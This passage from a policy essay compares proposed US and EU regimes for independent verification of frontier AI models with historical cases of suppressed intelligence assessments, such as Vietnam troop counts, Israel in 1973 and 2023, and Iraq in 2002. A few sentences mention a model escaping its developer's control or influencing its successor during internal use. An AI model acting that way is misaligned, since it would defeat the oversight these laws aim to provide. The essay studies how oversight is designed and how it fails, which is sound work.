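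Much would depend on how officials and courts interpret "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Taken literally, this could cover any model that now poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe, even if nobody expects an attack soon. But a cautious Secretary or a sceptical court might want evidence that disaster was close. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, seems to expect the narrower reading. It wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent.

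The Secretary could also do nothing. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell Congress when the Secretary declines a referral. Requiring written reasons for declining would be a small change, and would make it harder for the department to ignore a serious warning.

Even so, the bill would improve on current practice for most findings. Casper and his colleagues found no specific public response to most of the outside findings they examined. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to answer its verifier in writing, and a government official would see both the answer and the verifier's opinion of it.

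### The same finding under the EU rules

Now suppose the developer has signed the EU's Code and an evaluator it hired finds the same weakness ten days before launch. The evaluator tells the developer, which must take the finding into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer might block the known attacks, rerun its own tests and decide that the risk is now low enough. That conclusion may be fair, but the Code doesn't require the evaluator to agree with it.

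The AI Office receives the developer's report by about the day of release and does not have to approve it. If officials are worried, they can ask for more information. After consulting a board of member-state representatives, they can also test the model or hire experts to do it. The Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order.

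The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to move from one stage to the next, so the finding could stall at any of them, and the developer could sell the model throughout. However, the Commission does not need to show that catastrophe is imminent, and it can choose its own experts if it distrusts the developer's. An American order under the FRONTIER Act would come sooner but also expire sooner. The European procedure gives officials more time to build a case, but that helps little if attackers can use the model in the meantime.

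### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them. Release would wait while the agency looked for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, but that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill is before two House committees.

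In the example above, the model would have stayed off the market while the NSA tested its safeguards, and 30 days would often be long enough for that. But the NSA could lose its power over a release by not finishing in time, and the listed dangers don't include a model escaping its developer's control. The review would also come before release, so it would do little about earlier internal use.

Others in Congress would give different officials the power to intervene. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating another bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The July version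 of the FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to reconcile these plans before passing more than one.

### Amodei's plan for inspections and waiting periods

Dario Amodei's proposals have become more demanding during 2026. The framework Anthropic published in June would require developers to issue regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and that developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days. Federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict.

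In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei also proposed controls on how companies build models. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

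A model can influence its successor long before customers see either. The wait addresses this danger, which most of the other arrangements address late or not at all. Evaluators inside the company would have time to test the model and watch how staff used it. But somebody would have to decide which models were "much stronger", and developers could try to avoid the rule by improving a model in many small steps. A wait also achieves little if the developer can carry on unchanged when it ends, so Amodei's plan would need to include the power to block training, and the government would need a clear standard for using it.

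The table compares the voluntary arrangements with the main proposals.

| Arrangement and status | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator judges | Who receives the finding | What must follow if it is adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | The government | Covered models, under confidential criteria | The government | No public requirement |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing |
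| UK and US institutes (voluntary) | The government, by agreement with the developer | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The institute and the developer | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | The developer | Whether it followed its own framework | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | Publication, with possible penalties for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Whether its safeguards are adequate | The developer and the Under Secretary | A written reply; if the risk is imminent, a referral to the Secretary, who may suspend the model |
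| American AI Security Act (proposed) | The government, through the NSA | Help with cyberattacks and certain weapons | The NSA and the developer | The developer carries out recommendations before release, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Amodei's plans of June and November (proposed) | An assignment system for independent evaluators, in the June version | Catastrophic risks, including those from training | The government, and the public through a published review | The government may block a release or risky training |

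### Too few verifiers, and the temptation to choose a lenient one

Few organisations could now do the work a verification law would require. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could hold up developers as effectively as a ban. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. Khan pointed out that most of the institutions and definitions needed for OpenAI's proposed federal regime do not yet exist.

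The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by requiring verifiers only for the very largest developers and letting verifiers hire specialist subcontractors. It also delays the requirement until one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client, so the requirement would never take effect if nobody qualified. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and issued a licence that same day, the requirement would begin about 18 months after the bill passed.

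Meanwhile, the July text would already stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready. This condition is sensible because without it, the country could lose the Illinois audits and have no federal replacement for a year or more. Trahan's revision would mostly solve this problem by preserving stricter state laws.

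Even with enough verifiers, a developer could pick the most lenient one, because the FRONTIER Act lets it choose and does not expressly stop it from replacing a verifier after a bad report. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the arrangement, saying that it uses the industry's specialists and their competitive incentives. Fathom expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods, since a verifier whose work fails can lose its licence.

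Competition could just as easily reward leniency, because a verifier would have so few possible customers that losing one could ruin it. The threat to its licence works only if somebody discovers the mistake, preferably before it leads to a catastrophe. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one, which would make leniency risky if done often and at random. Anthropic's June framework goes further by proposing a system of ratings and assignments to match evaluators with developers and prevent what it calls "evaluator shopping". Assignment deals with the cause of the problem and would be easy to add to the FRONTIER Act.

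### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture could begin with the people who write the standards. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom run evaluation organisations, note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They also argue that laws focused on catastrophe adopt an agenda set by developers and neglect more common harms, such as those from an AI system that screens job applicants.

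Its remedies include an arbitrator to settle disputes over access and a separate panel to review contested findings. Evaluators could also report that they lacked enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding evidence. This option would help in every arrangement described here. Broadening the law to cover everyday harms is less clearly an improvement, because the few available evaluators would have to assess far more systems.

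Critics also distrust the developers' motives for supporting regulation. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, the first time it had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a new competitor out of business. But the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, so start-ups would escape most of the cost. The suspicion is more reasonable about details such as who chooses the verifier, because a rule that sounds strict can leave the developer in control.

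Giving the power to government moves the pressure onto officials. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, whose job also includes promoting American business. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The inquiry shows why one official's discretion is a weak safeguard, though it does not prove misconduct. The NSA has a different conflict, because it hacks foreign networks and might want to use the capabilities it would be judging.

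There is little evidence yet on whether legal force would survive this pressure. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the American proposals are still bills. New York's experience is discouraging, since its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases was removed before the law took effect. A regulator could resist pressure more easily if the law made the first step automatic. Under Gottheimer's bill, the release is held unless the government fails to act, while under the FRONTIER Act it goes ahead unless the Secretary decides to confront the company.

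## Intelligence analysts whose assessments were suppressed

Governments have long employed intelligence analysts to study secret and public information about other countries and write assessments for the generals, ministers and presidents who decide what to do. The job includes telling these officials things they would rather not hear. Some unwelcome assessments never reached them, or reached them with the unwelcome parts removed. Declassified files, court testimony and official inquiries have shown how this happened, usually years later.

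Politicization, which means distorting an assessment or its use to suit a policy preference, explains only some of these cases. Superiors may also hold back a report because they think it is wrong, and the consequences can be just as bad.

### Vietnam, 1967: a negotiated number

Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), began studying the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, in 1965. He first noticed how many of them were deserting. He then concluded from captured documents that there were two or three times as many insurgents as the official count, enough to bear the losses. Robert Sinclair, a former colleague, remembers him in *A Review of Who the Hell Are We Fighting?* (2006) as brilliant, obsessive and very hard to manage.

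The official count of enemy forces came from MACV, the American military command in Saigon. The United States was fighting a war of attrition, and in 1967 MACV predicted that the enemy would soon be losing men faster than it could replace them. A much larger enemy force would have undermined that prediction. Most of the disagreement was about irregulars, such as part-time guerrillas and village militia. MACV's figure for them had stayed at 112,760 for a year and a half, while the CIA's estimators thought there were 250,000 to 300,000.

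Harold Ford gives the competing totals in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history he wrote for the agency after a career as one of its analysts.

| Source | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|
| National estimate, July 1966 | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| Adams, December 1966 | 600,000 |
| MACV, May 1967 | 292,000 |
| CIA, May 1967 | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| Saigon agreement, September 1967 | 249,000, plus 85,000 political organisers; no figure for militia and similar irregulars |
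| National estimate, November 1967 | 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas; no figure for militia |

Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, wanted a single figure for the November document, a national estimate giving all the intelligence agencies' joint view. In September he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to get one. At the time, Carver favoured the higher numbers. He cabled that MACV's officers were stonewalling, evidently under orders to keep the total below 300,000. Carver's deputy, George Allen, said that Robert Komer, a presidential aide who ran the programme to win over the countryside, told Carver the true figure was "beside the point". Komer feared that somebody would leak a larger number and cause a public disaster.

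After three days Carver gave way. The two sides agreed on a total by leaving the militia out of the count, though they still disagreed about the enemy. Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered this. Helms later said he did not remember doing so, but that Carver knew Helms wanted the question settled and did not care which figures they chose. Helms was also defending the CIA's view that bombing was not seriously hampering the enemy, and he may not have wanted a second fight with the military.

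The November estimate warned, deep in its text, that the whole communist organisation was considerably larger than the military force it had counted. But the table at the front suggested that the enemy had shrunk by tens of thousands in 16 months. Eight days later the American commander, General William Westmoreland, told reporters that enemy strength was steadily declining. On 30 January 1968, at the start of the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacking Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals.

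Several officers who had defended MACV's number later disowned it. Daniel Graham, who had led the command's estimates team, told Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed the figure, but that it was the command's position. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who was responsible for the count, had told Allen privately in July 1967 that he too thought the total was about 500,000.

The true total is harder to establish. Adams accused the CIA of a cover-up. Its director, William Colby, replied in a 1975 statement to a House committee that the agency had repeatedly told senior officials since 1965 that the military's figures were probably too low. He accused Adams of counting soldiers, political organisers and village militia as one enemy army, and doubted that anyone in Washington or Hanoi had ever known the precise numbers. Colby's documents are good evidence against the charge that the CIA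 hid its opinion from the cabinet, but they do not explain why it endorsed a joint estimate that its own specialists thought misleading.

The historian Edwin Moïse, who wrote a book on Tet and acknowledges taking a side in the dispute, considers it proven that MACV deliberately distorted its estimates. But he faults a 1982 CBS documentary for implying that President Lyndon Johnson did not know about the larger figures. He also points out that Tet was a military victory for the Americans, so the offensive does not show that Adams's 600,000 was right. The agreed number probably misled the public most, since American officials in Saigon wrote to Washington mainly about how the press would react to a higher one.

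Adams kept protesting after his colleagues stopped. His superiors pressed him to resign, and he smuggled classified papers out of the agency, burying some in the woods near his farm. Hawkins and Allen agreed with him but did not back him in 1967. Hawkins felt bound by military discipline. Allen thought of resigning, but he had four daughters to support and knew no other work. Both testified for Adams's side when Westmoreland sued CBS. By then they had retired, so testifying could no longer end their careers.

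### Demanding agreement

The intelligence agencies had already produced one misleading estimate on Vietnam in 1963, that time under pressure from the CIA's own director, John McCone. In February their representatives drafted an assessment that the struggle would be "protracted and costly", citing poor leadership, low morale and communist infiltration of the South Vietnamese army. McCone thought this too gloomy, so he sent the draft back and told its writers to ask senior policymakers for their views. The final version, in April, found that communist progress had been "blunted" and the situation was improving. McCone told President Kennedy that it indicated "we could win".

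The situation worsened within weeks, and in November South Vietnamese officers overthrew and killed the president the United States had been supporting. McCone had been pessimistic about Vietnam the year before, so he was not simply speaking for the optimists. But the procedure he imposed made the estimate useless as a check on policy, because the people it was supposed to inform had helped write it.

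The White House could also request only favorable findings. In September 1967 Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, asked for a list of only positive developments in the war. Allen's office refused to write it, but another part of the CIA did so at Helms's request. Every item on the list may have been accurate, but Helms attached a note warning that the list as a whole did not give a true picture. According to Allen, Rostow removed the note and gave the president the good news. Rostow also asked Allen more than once whose side he was on.

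### Israel, 1973 and 2023: warnings that stopped on the way up

On 1 and 3 October 1973, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents indicating Egypt was preparing for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Chaim Herzog, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in *The War of Atonement* (1975) that Gedalia did not pass the reports on because headquarters had already decided that the Egyptians were only holding an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

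The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed a theory that officers called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The research branch of military intelligence therefore explained away an unprecedented build-up on both fronts. The day before the attack, it still rated the probability of war as low.

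Like Siman-Tov, Aviezer Ya'ari, who led the Syrian section, doubted this. He broke procedure to tell Northern Command that war was likely in October, and his superior reprimanded him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, received an urgent warning of a joint attack nearly 24 hours before it began. The Times of Israel reported that he kept the warning from the government for more than ten hours.

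The commission described officers who believed their theory and read every new report in light of it. They do not seem to have been shielding ministers from bad news. The commission recommended removing the chief of staff, the head of research and Zeira, but cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility because he had followed his professional advisers. Only one organisation in the country assessed intelligence then, so ministers had nobody else to ask.

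Fifty years later Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, had a Hamas plan that the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". It described how to overrun the army division guarding the Gaza border. The Jerusalem Post reported that an analyst in the unit saw in July 2023 that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. Its fighters practised shooting down aircraft and occupying a kibbutz and a military base, and used the Quranic quotation at the top of the document. The analyst warned that Hamas was building the capacity to carry out the plan. A colonel called the scenario "totally imaginative" and advised patience.

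That autumn a sergeant in Unit 8200, known publicly as "V", emailed senior officers that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. Lawfare describes another report, which predicted that Hamas would take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior officials say they flagged it and their seniors ignored them. On 7 October Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

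The senior officers had a reason for their doubts. Most of those who discussed the plan saw it as a guide for building up forces over years, according to Ynet's *Jericho Wall*, and the Hamas commander who turned it into a detailed blueprint opposed carrying it out. A captured plan does not prove that anyone has decided to use it, but exercises that followed it step by step were evidence about whether Hamas had. The analyst who had noticed those exercises could not persuade a colonel to reconsider.

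### Iraq, 2002: dissents that lost their readers

When President George W. Bush took office in 2001, American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Then they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, The New York Times reported. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which had the government's best centrifuge engineers, thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau.

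Nobody suppressed these dissents inside the government. The national estimate of October 2002 recorded both, although the majority sided with the CIA. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the larger conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, which the Energy Department accepted on other evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the administration played down the dissents in public before the war. In a 2008 speech reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, complained that officials had left out the disagreements and spoken with more certainty than the agencies had. His committee's report that year made similar criticisms, though most of the committee's Republicans opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

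After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already concluded in 2004 that the evidence available before the war indicated the same thing.

Brian Jones led the experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. On 24 September 2002 the government published a dossier saying that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. In *There was a lack of substantive evidence*, Jones explained that the claim came from a source with no known record of reliability, through a second source whom the service trusted. He put his objections in a memorandum a few days before the dossier was published, and later told the public inquiry that the government had "over-egged" its case, The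 Independent reported.

Jones's superiors told him that other intelligence supported the dossier but was too sensitive for his staff to see. He could record his objection but not examine the evidence they used to overrule him. The British secret service withdrew that intelligence as unreliable in July 2003. A 2004 review led by Lord Butler concluded that Jones's experts should have seen it.

The earlier Hutton Inquiry had looked into how officials drafted the dossier, after the death of the weapons expert David Kelly. Lord Hutton largely cleared the government, but he thought the official in charge, John Scarlett, might have been "subconsciously influenced" by suggestions from the prime minister's press staff, according to a British Academy article. If Hutton was right, an honest official can strengthen a claim without noticing, even when there is no improper order for an inquiry to find.

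### The United States, 2025: removing the author

In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport alleged members. In emails that later became public, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The council kept its main conclusion and recorded a partial dissent from FBI analysts, who thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

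The assessment became public in May through a freedom-of-information request. Days later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reported the government's explanation that Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, so each side was accusing the other of politicizing it. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* repeated a Fox News report that Collins was associated with Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director who had signed a letter that Trump's supporters resented. That would be a political objection to Collins and would not identify any error in the assessment.

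The second case followed American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's programme. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, made with limited confidence, found less damage. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. In *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran*, the Associated Press confirmed the dismissal through people familiar with the decision.

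The government gave almost no reason for firing Kruse. An official who spoke to the Washington Examiner did not explain the decision (*Hegseth fires director of Defense Intelligence Agency*), while The Daily Beast cited a report that Hegseth had lost confidence in him. Hegseth removed two other senior officers at the same time, neither of whom had assessed the strikes, so the timing is suggestive but does not prove the motive. Senator Mark Warner said the administration was treating intelligence "as a loyalty test" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

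It is also less clear than in the older cases who was right. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that Iran's programme had been set back one to two years, which was longer than the few months in press accounts of the first assessment but well short of obliteration. An early, low-confidence assessment can turn out to be wrong even when the analysts did their work well. If a director can lose the job over one, successors have reason to delay their assessments until they know what the president has said.

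The methods used in all these cases differ in what the decision-maker ends up seeing, and so in what might prevent them.

| Method | Example | What the decision-maker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a report in the chain of command | Siman-Tov, 1973; Unit 8200, 2023 | Nothing, or the majority view alone |
| Negotiating a number | MACV and the CIA, 1967 | A false agreement |
| Demanding agreement | McCone's revision, 1963 | Their own opinion in an official document |
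| Burying a dissent | Aluminium tubes, 2002 | The dissent, though the public does not |
| Withholding the evidence | Jones, 2002 | An objection that its author cannot fully argue |
| Removing the author | Collins and Langan-Riekhof, 2025 | That assessment, but perhaps not the next one |

### Honest mistakes, and the outsiders of Team B

The inquiries into Iraq do not support the view that political pressure explains most intelligence failures, or that a government could fix them by leaving analysts alone. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraqi weapons. The presidential WMD Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2005 after interviewing hundreds of current and former intelligence officials. It mostly blamed poor sources and untested assumptions, but added that analysts had worked in a climate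 that did not encourage scepticism.

Paul Pillar, who had been the senior analyst for the Middle East, disagreed in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006). He argued that policymakers can distort intelligence without asking anyone to change a word, by repeatedly requesting more work on the claims they like. Investigators who ask analysts whether they gave in to pressure will tend to miss this, and few analysts would want to admit it if they had. Even so, political pressure is not needed to explain the CIA engineers' technical mistake about the tubes, which other engineers had pointed out.

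Analysts can also suppress one another's assessments. In November and December 1967, a small group at the CIA's Saigon station, led by Bob Layton, sent Washington three warnings of an all-out communist offensive. The second predicted that the coming campaign would probably decide the future direction of the war. Carver forwarded it to Rostow with a note saying that it was not the agency's considered view and rested on questionable assumptions. He was right about the agency's view. On the day Layton's group finished the second warning, headquarters analysts issued a study concluding that the enemy felt no need to change strategy.

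The official review after Tet was little help in learning from this. Ford found that it included Layton's second warning but left out Carver's note and the study from headquarters. Colby later gave the review to Congress as evidence that the agency had done well.

Some critics concluded that the remedy was to bring in outsiders. In 1976 the president's intelligence advisory board persuaded the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, to let outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet power. The best-known of these panels, Team B, assessed Soviet strategic objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its organisers deliberately chose people who were more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the CIA. One member was Daniel Graham, the officer who had defended MACV's numbers in Saigon.

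Team B argued, reasonably, that the CIA counted weapons carefully but assumed too readily that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B's own predictions were often worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist anyway. The CIA later decided that its own estimates had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces were modernising, so the outsiders on Team B had been pushing in the wrong direction.

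Somebody leaked Team B's conclusions, and opponents of arms control used them for years. The panel was independent of the CIA, but its organisers knew in advance roughly what it would say. A fairer exercise would have included a second panel whose members tended to think the CIA was too alarmist.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

Every case here is subject to selection bias. Investigators start after a disaster and look for people who foresaw it. They seldom look for warnings that superiors rejected and that proved wrong, so the analysts who are remembered are mostly those who turned out to be right.

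In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised because of signs that Egypt would attack. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, and no attack came. Being right made him more credible that October, when he again thought war unlikely and was wrong. Anyone who had seen only the spring would have thought he had the courage to disagree with a costly false alarm.

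Adams's record is mixed as well. He also estimated that the Viet Cong had 30,000 agents inside South Vietnam's government and army. Colby noted that Adams himself classed only about a tenth of them as effective hard-core agents, and that Adams had called the total a broad order of magnitude in his report. Superiors who had already argued with him about another large estimate had some reason to be wary of this one.

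The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event turned out makes people judge that outcome to have been much more predictable. Roberta Wohlstetter had described the practical side of this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had many signals of a Japanese attack in 1941, mixed with many more that pointed elsewhere. Siman-Tov's reports look unmistakable now partly because nobody reprints the other reports Gedalia received that week.

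The inquiries into these cases can show that a particular warning deserved a hearing, but not that governments should usually believe dissenters. None of them counted all the dissents that superiors overrode and checked how many were right. In several cases, the inquiries do establish misconduct that was wrong regardless of what happened next. For example, MACV's officers defended a figure they did not believe, which would have been dishonest even if the Tet offensive had never happened.

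### Kent's distance and Gates's closeness

People in American intelligence have argued since the 1940s about how close analysts should be to the policymakers they serve. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), he wanted analysts close enough to know what policymakers needed, but not so close that they lost their objectivity and began to argue for a policy. He is now associated with keeping a distance, though the book treats too much distance as the greater danger.

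Robert Gates, who took charge of the CIA's analysis in 1982, thought it had become too remote from the officials it was meant to help. He wanted analysts to learn what those officials were working on and write papers they could use, because an assessment can't protect anyone if it goes unused. He reviewed drafts himself and sent back many that he found vague or poorly argued.

Some of Gates's staff believed he was also sending back conclusions he disliked. When President Bush nominated him to lead the CIA in 1991, several former colleagues, including Harold Ford, testified against him. They complained in particular about a 1985 paper that made the case for Soviet involvement in the attempt to kill Pope John Paul II and included little of the evidence against it. Gates denied slanting intelligence, and the Senate confirmed him. In 1992 he told the CIA's analysts that politicization was a real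 danger and appointed an ombudsman to hear complaints about it.

Vietnam offers evidence for both men's views. Carver briefed the defence secretary every Monday and was more optimistic than most of his colleagues until the Tet offensive. He used his access to undercut Layton's warning. But after Tet, the same access helped him persuade President Johnson to give up trying to win the war, which no analyst who kept his distance could have done. McCone lost his access in 1965 by disagreeing with Johnson about bombing, and soon resigned. Helms had watched this happen, which may be why he avoided a confrontation two years later. Distance did not protect Kent's own office, which wrote the estimate that McCone sent back to be rewritten in 1963.

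In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner offers a better explanation of when leaders interfere. In his account, Johnson's administration largely ignored gloomy intelligence in 1964, when few people outside government would see it. By 1967 the administration had publicly committed itself to the claim that it was winning and faced growing opposition at home, so an official document that contradicted the claim had become dangerous. Iraq in 2002 and the two American cases of 2025 fit this pattern, which suggests that analysts need the most protection after a leader has made a public claim, however closely they work with him.

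### What the remedies changed

American national estimates have long allowed an agency to state its disagreement in the document. In 2002, this let the president's advisers read that the government's centrifuge specialists rejected the CIA's view of the tubes, but it did not stop them from leaving the disagreement out of speeches. In 1967, the CIA had no dissent to record because its director, Helms, had agreed to the military's figures. The right to dissent belongs to the agency, so it is of little use to an analyst whose director has already agreed.

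In 2004 Congress created the post of director of national intelligence, after investigations into the attacks of September 2001 found that agencies had not shared what they knew. The law also required the director to arrange for alternative analysis, make someone responsible for analytic integrity, and give analysts someone to complain to. The National Intelligence Council moved from the CIA director's control to the new office. In 2007 the council reported that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons four years earlier. The finding was awkward for the president, who had been warning about that work, but the government published the report's main findings.

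But the president appoints the director and can dismiss him or her at will. The reform took the council out of the control of the head of the CIA but placed it under another political appointee, who removed its leaders in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that those dismissals hurt morale and that the office had shrunk from a little over 2,000 employees to 1,300 by the time Gabbard left in June 2026.

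**Directive 203**, an order from the director of national intelligence, has set common standards for American intelligence analysis since 2007. Assessments must be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, and must draw on all available sources. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, state how confident they are and why, separate evidence from assumption, and consider alternatives. These rules directly address the errors over Iraq, because analysts following them would have had to write much more about how little anyone knew.

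The directive's standards govern only what analysts write. In its paper on Tren de Aragua, the council recorded dissent and kept its conclusion under pressure, much as the standards intend, but the standards did not protect the people who led the work.

An analyst who suspects politicization can complain to an ombudsman outside the chain of command. In January 2021 the national intelligence ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate on how the agencies had handled foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had delayed or altered some analysis about Russia, and that some analysts working on China had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disliked the administration's policies. He criticised both groups, which made the report more believable. But it arrived two months after the election, and an ombudsman can only investigate and recommend.

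**Israel's devil's advocate.** After 1973 Israel built up assessment staffs outside military intelligence, and military intelligence set up a small review department to argue against its own conclusions. The department can write directly to senior decision-makers, so a middle-ranking officer cannot stop its papers as Gedalia stopped Siman-Tov's. Half a century later, the department did not change the shared belief that Hamas did not want a war. The domestic security service, a separate organisation, had made the same mistake, so its assessment did not correct that of military intelligence.

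A unit whose job is to disagree also becomes easy to discount, because its readers know it would have disagreed anyway. The analyst in Unit 8200, by contrast, disagreed because of something specific Hamas had done. Israel let its official sceptics bypass the chain of command, but a sergeant with evidence still had to go through it and convince a colonel.

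## How far AI evaluation resembles intelligence analysis

Governments and AI developers both ask experts to assess dangers, and both can ignore what the experts find. The intelligence cases suggest where to look for suppressed findings in AI evaluation. But evaluators have some advantages over analysts, and developers can control the evidence in some ways that no government can.

### What the two have in common

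Governments and AI developers both usually hope for a particular answer, which makes a finding easier to suppress. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that without hard constraints a company can easily persuade itself to cut testing short to keep up with its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. A developer's preference is at least easier to predict than a government's. Leaders wanted reassurance about Vietnam and alarm about Iraq, while a developer close to a launch almost always wants to hear that the model is safe, so readers know in which direction any pressure would bias a finding.

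The recipient also controls what the experts see and who reads their work. This control helps a developer more than a government, because intelligence agencies keep collecting information on subjects the president would rather avoid, while an evaluator can't collect any unless the developer invites it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that developers who arrange reviews case by case may commission them when they expect good results.

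Secrecy has legitimate uses in both fields, but it also makes findings easier to suppress. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer may therefore have legitimate security reasons to worry about what information an evaluator keeps. However, an analyst who leaks a classified assessment risks prison, while an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement more often risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access.

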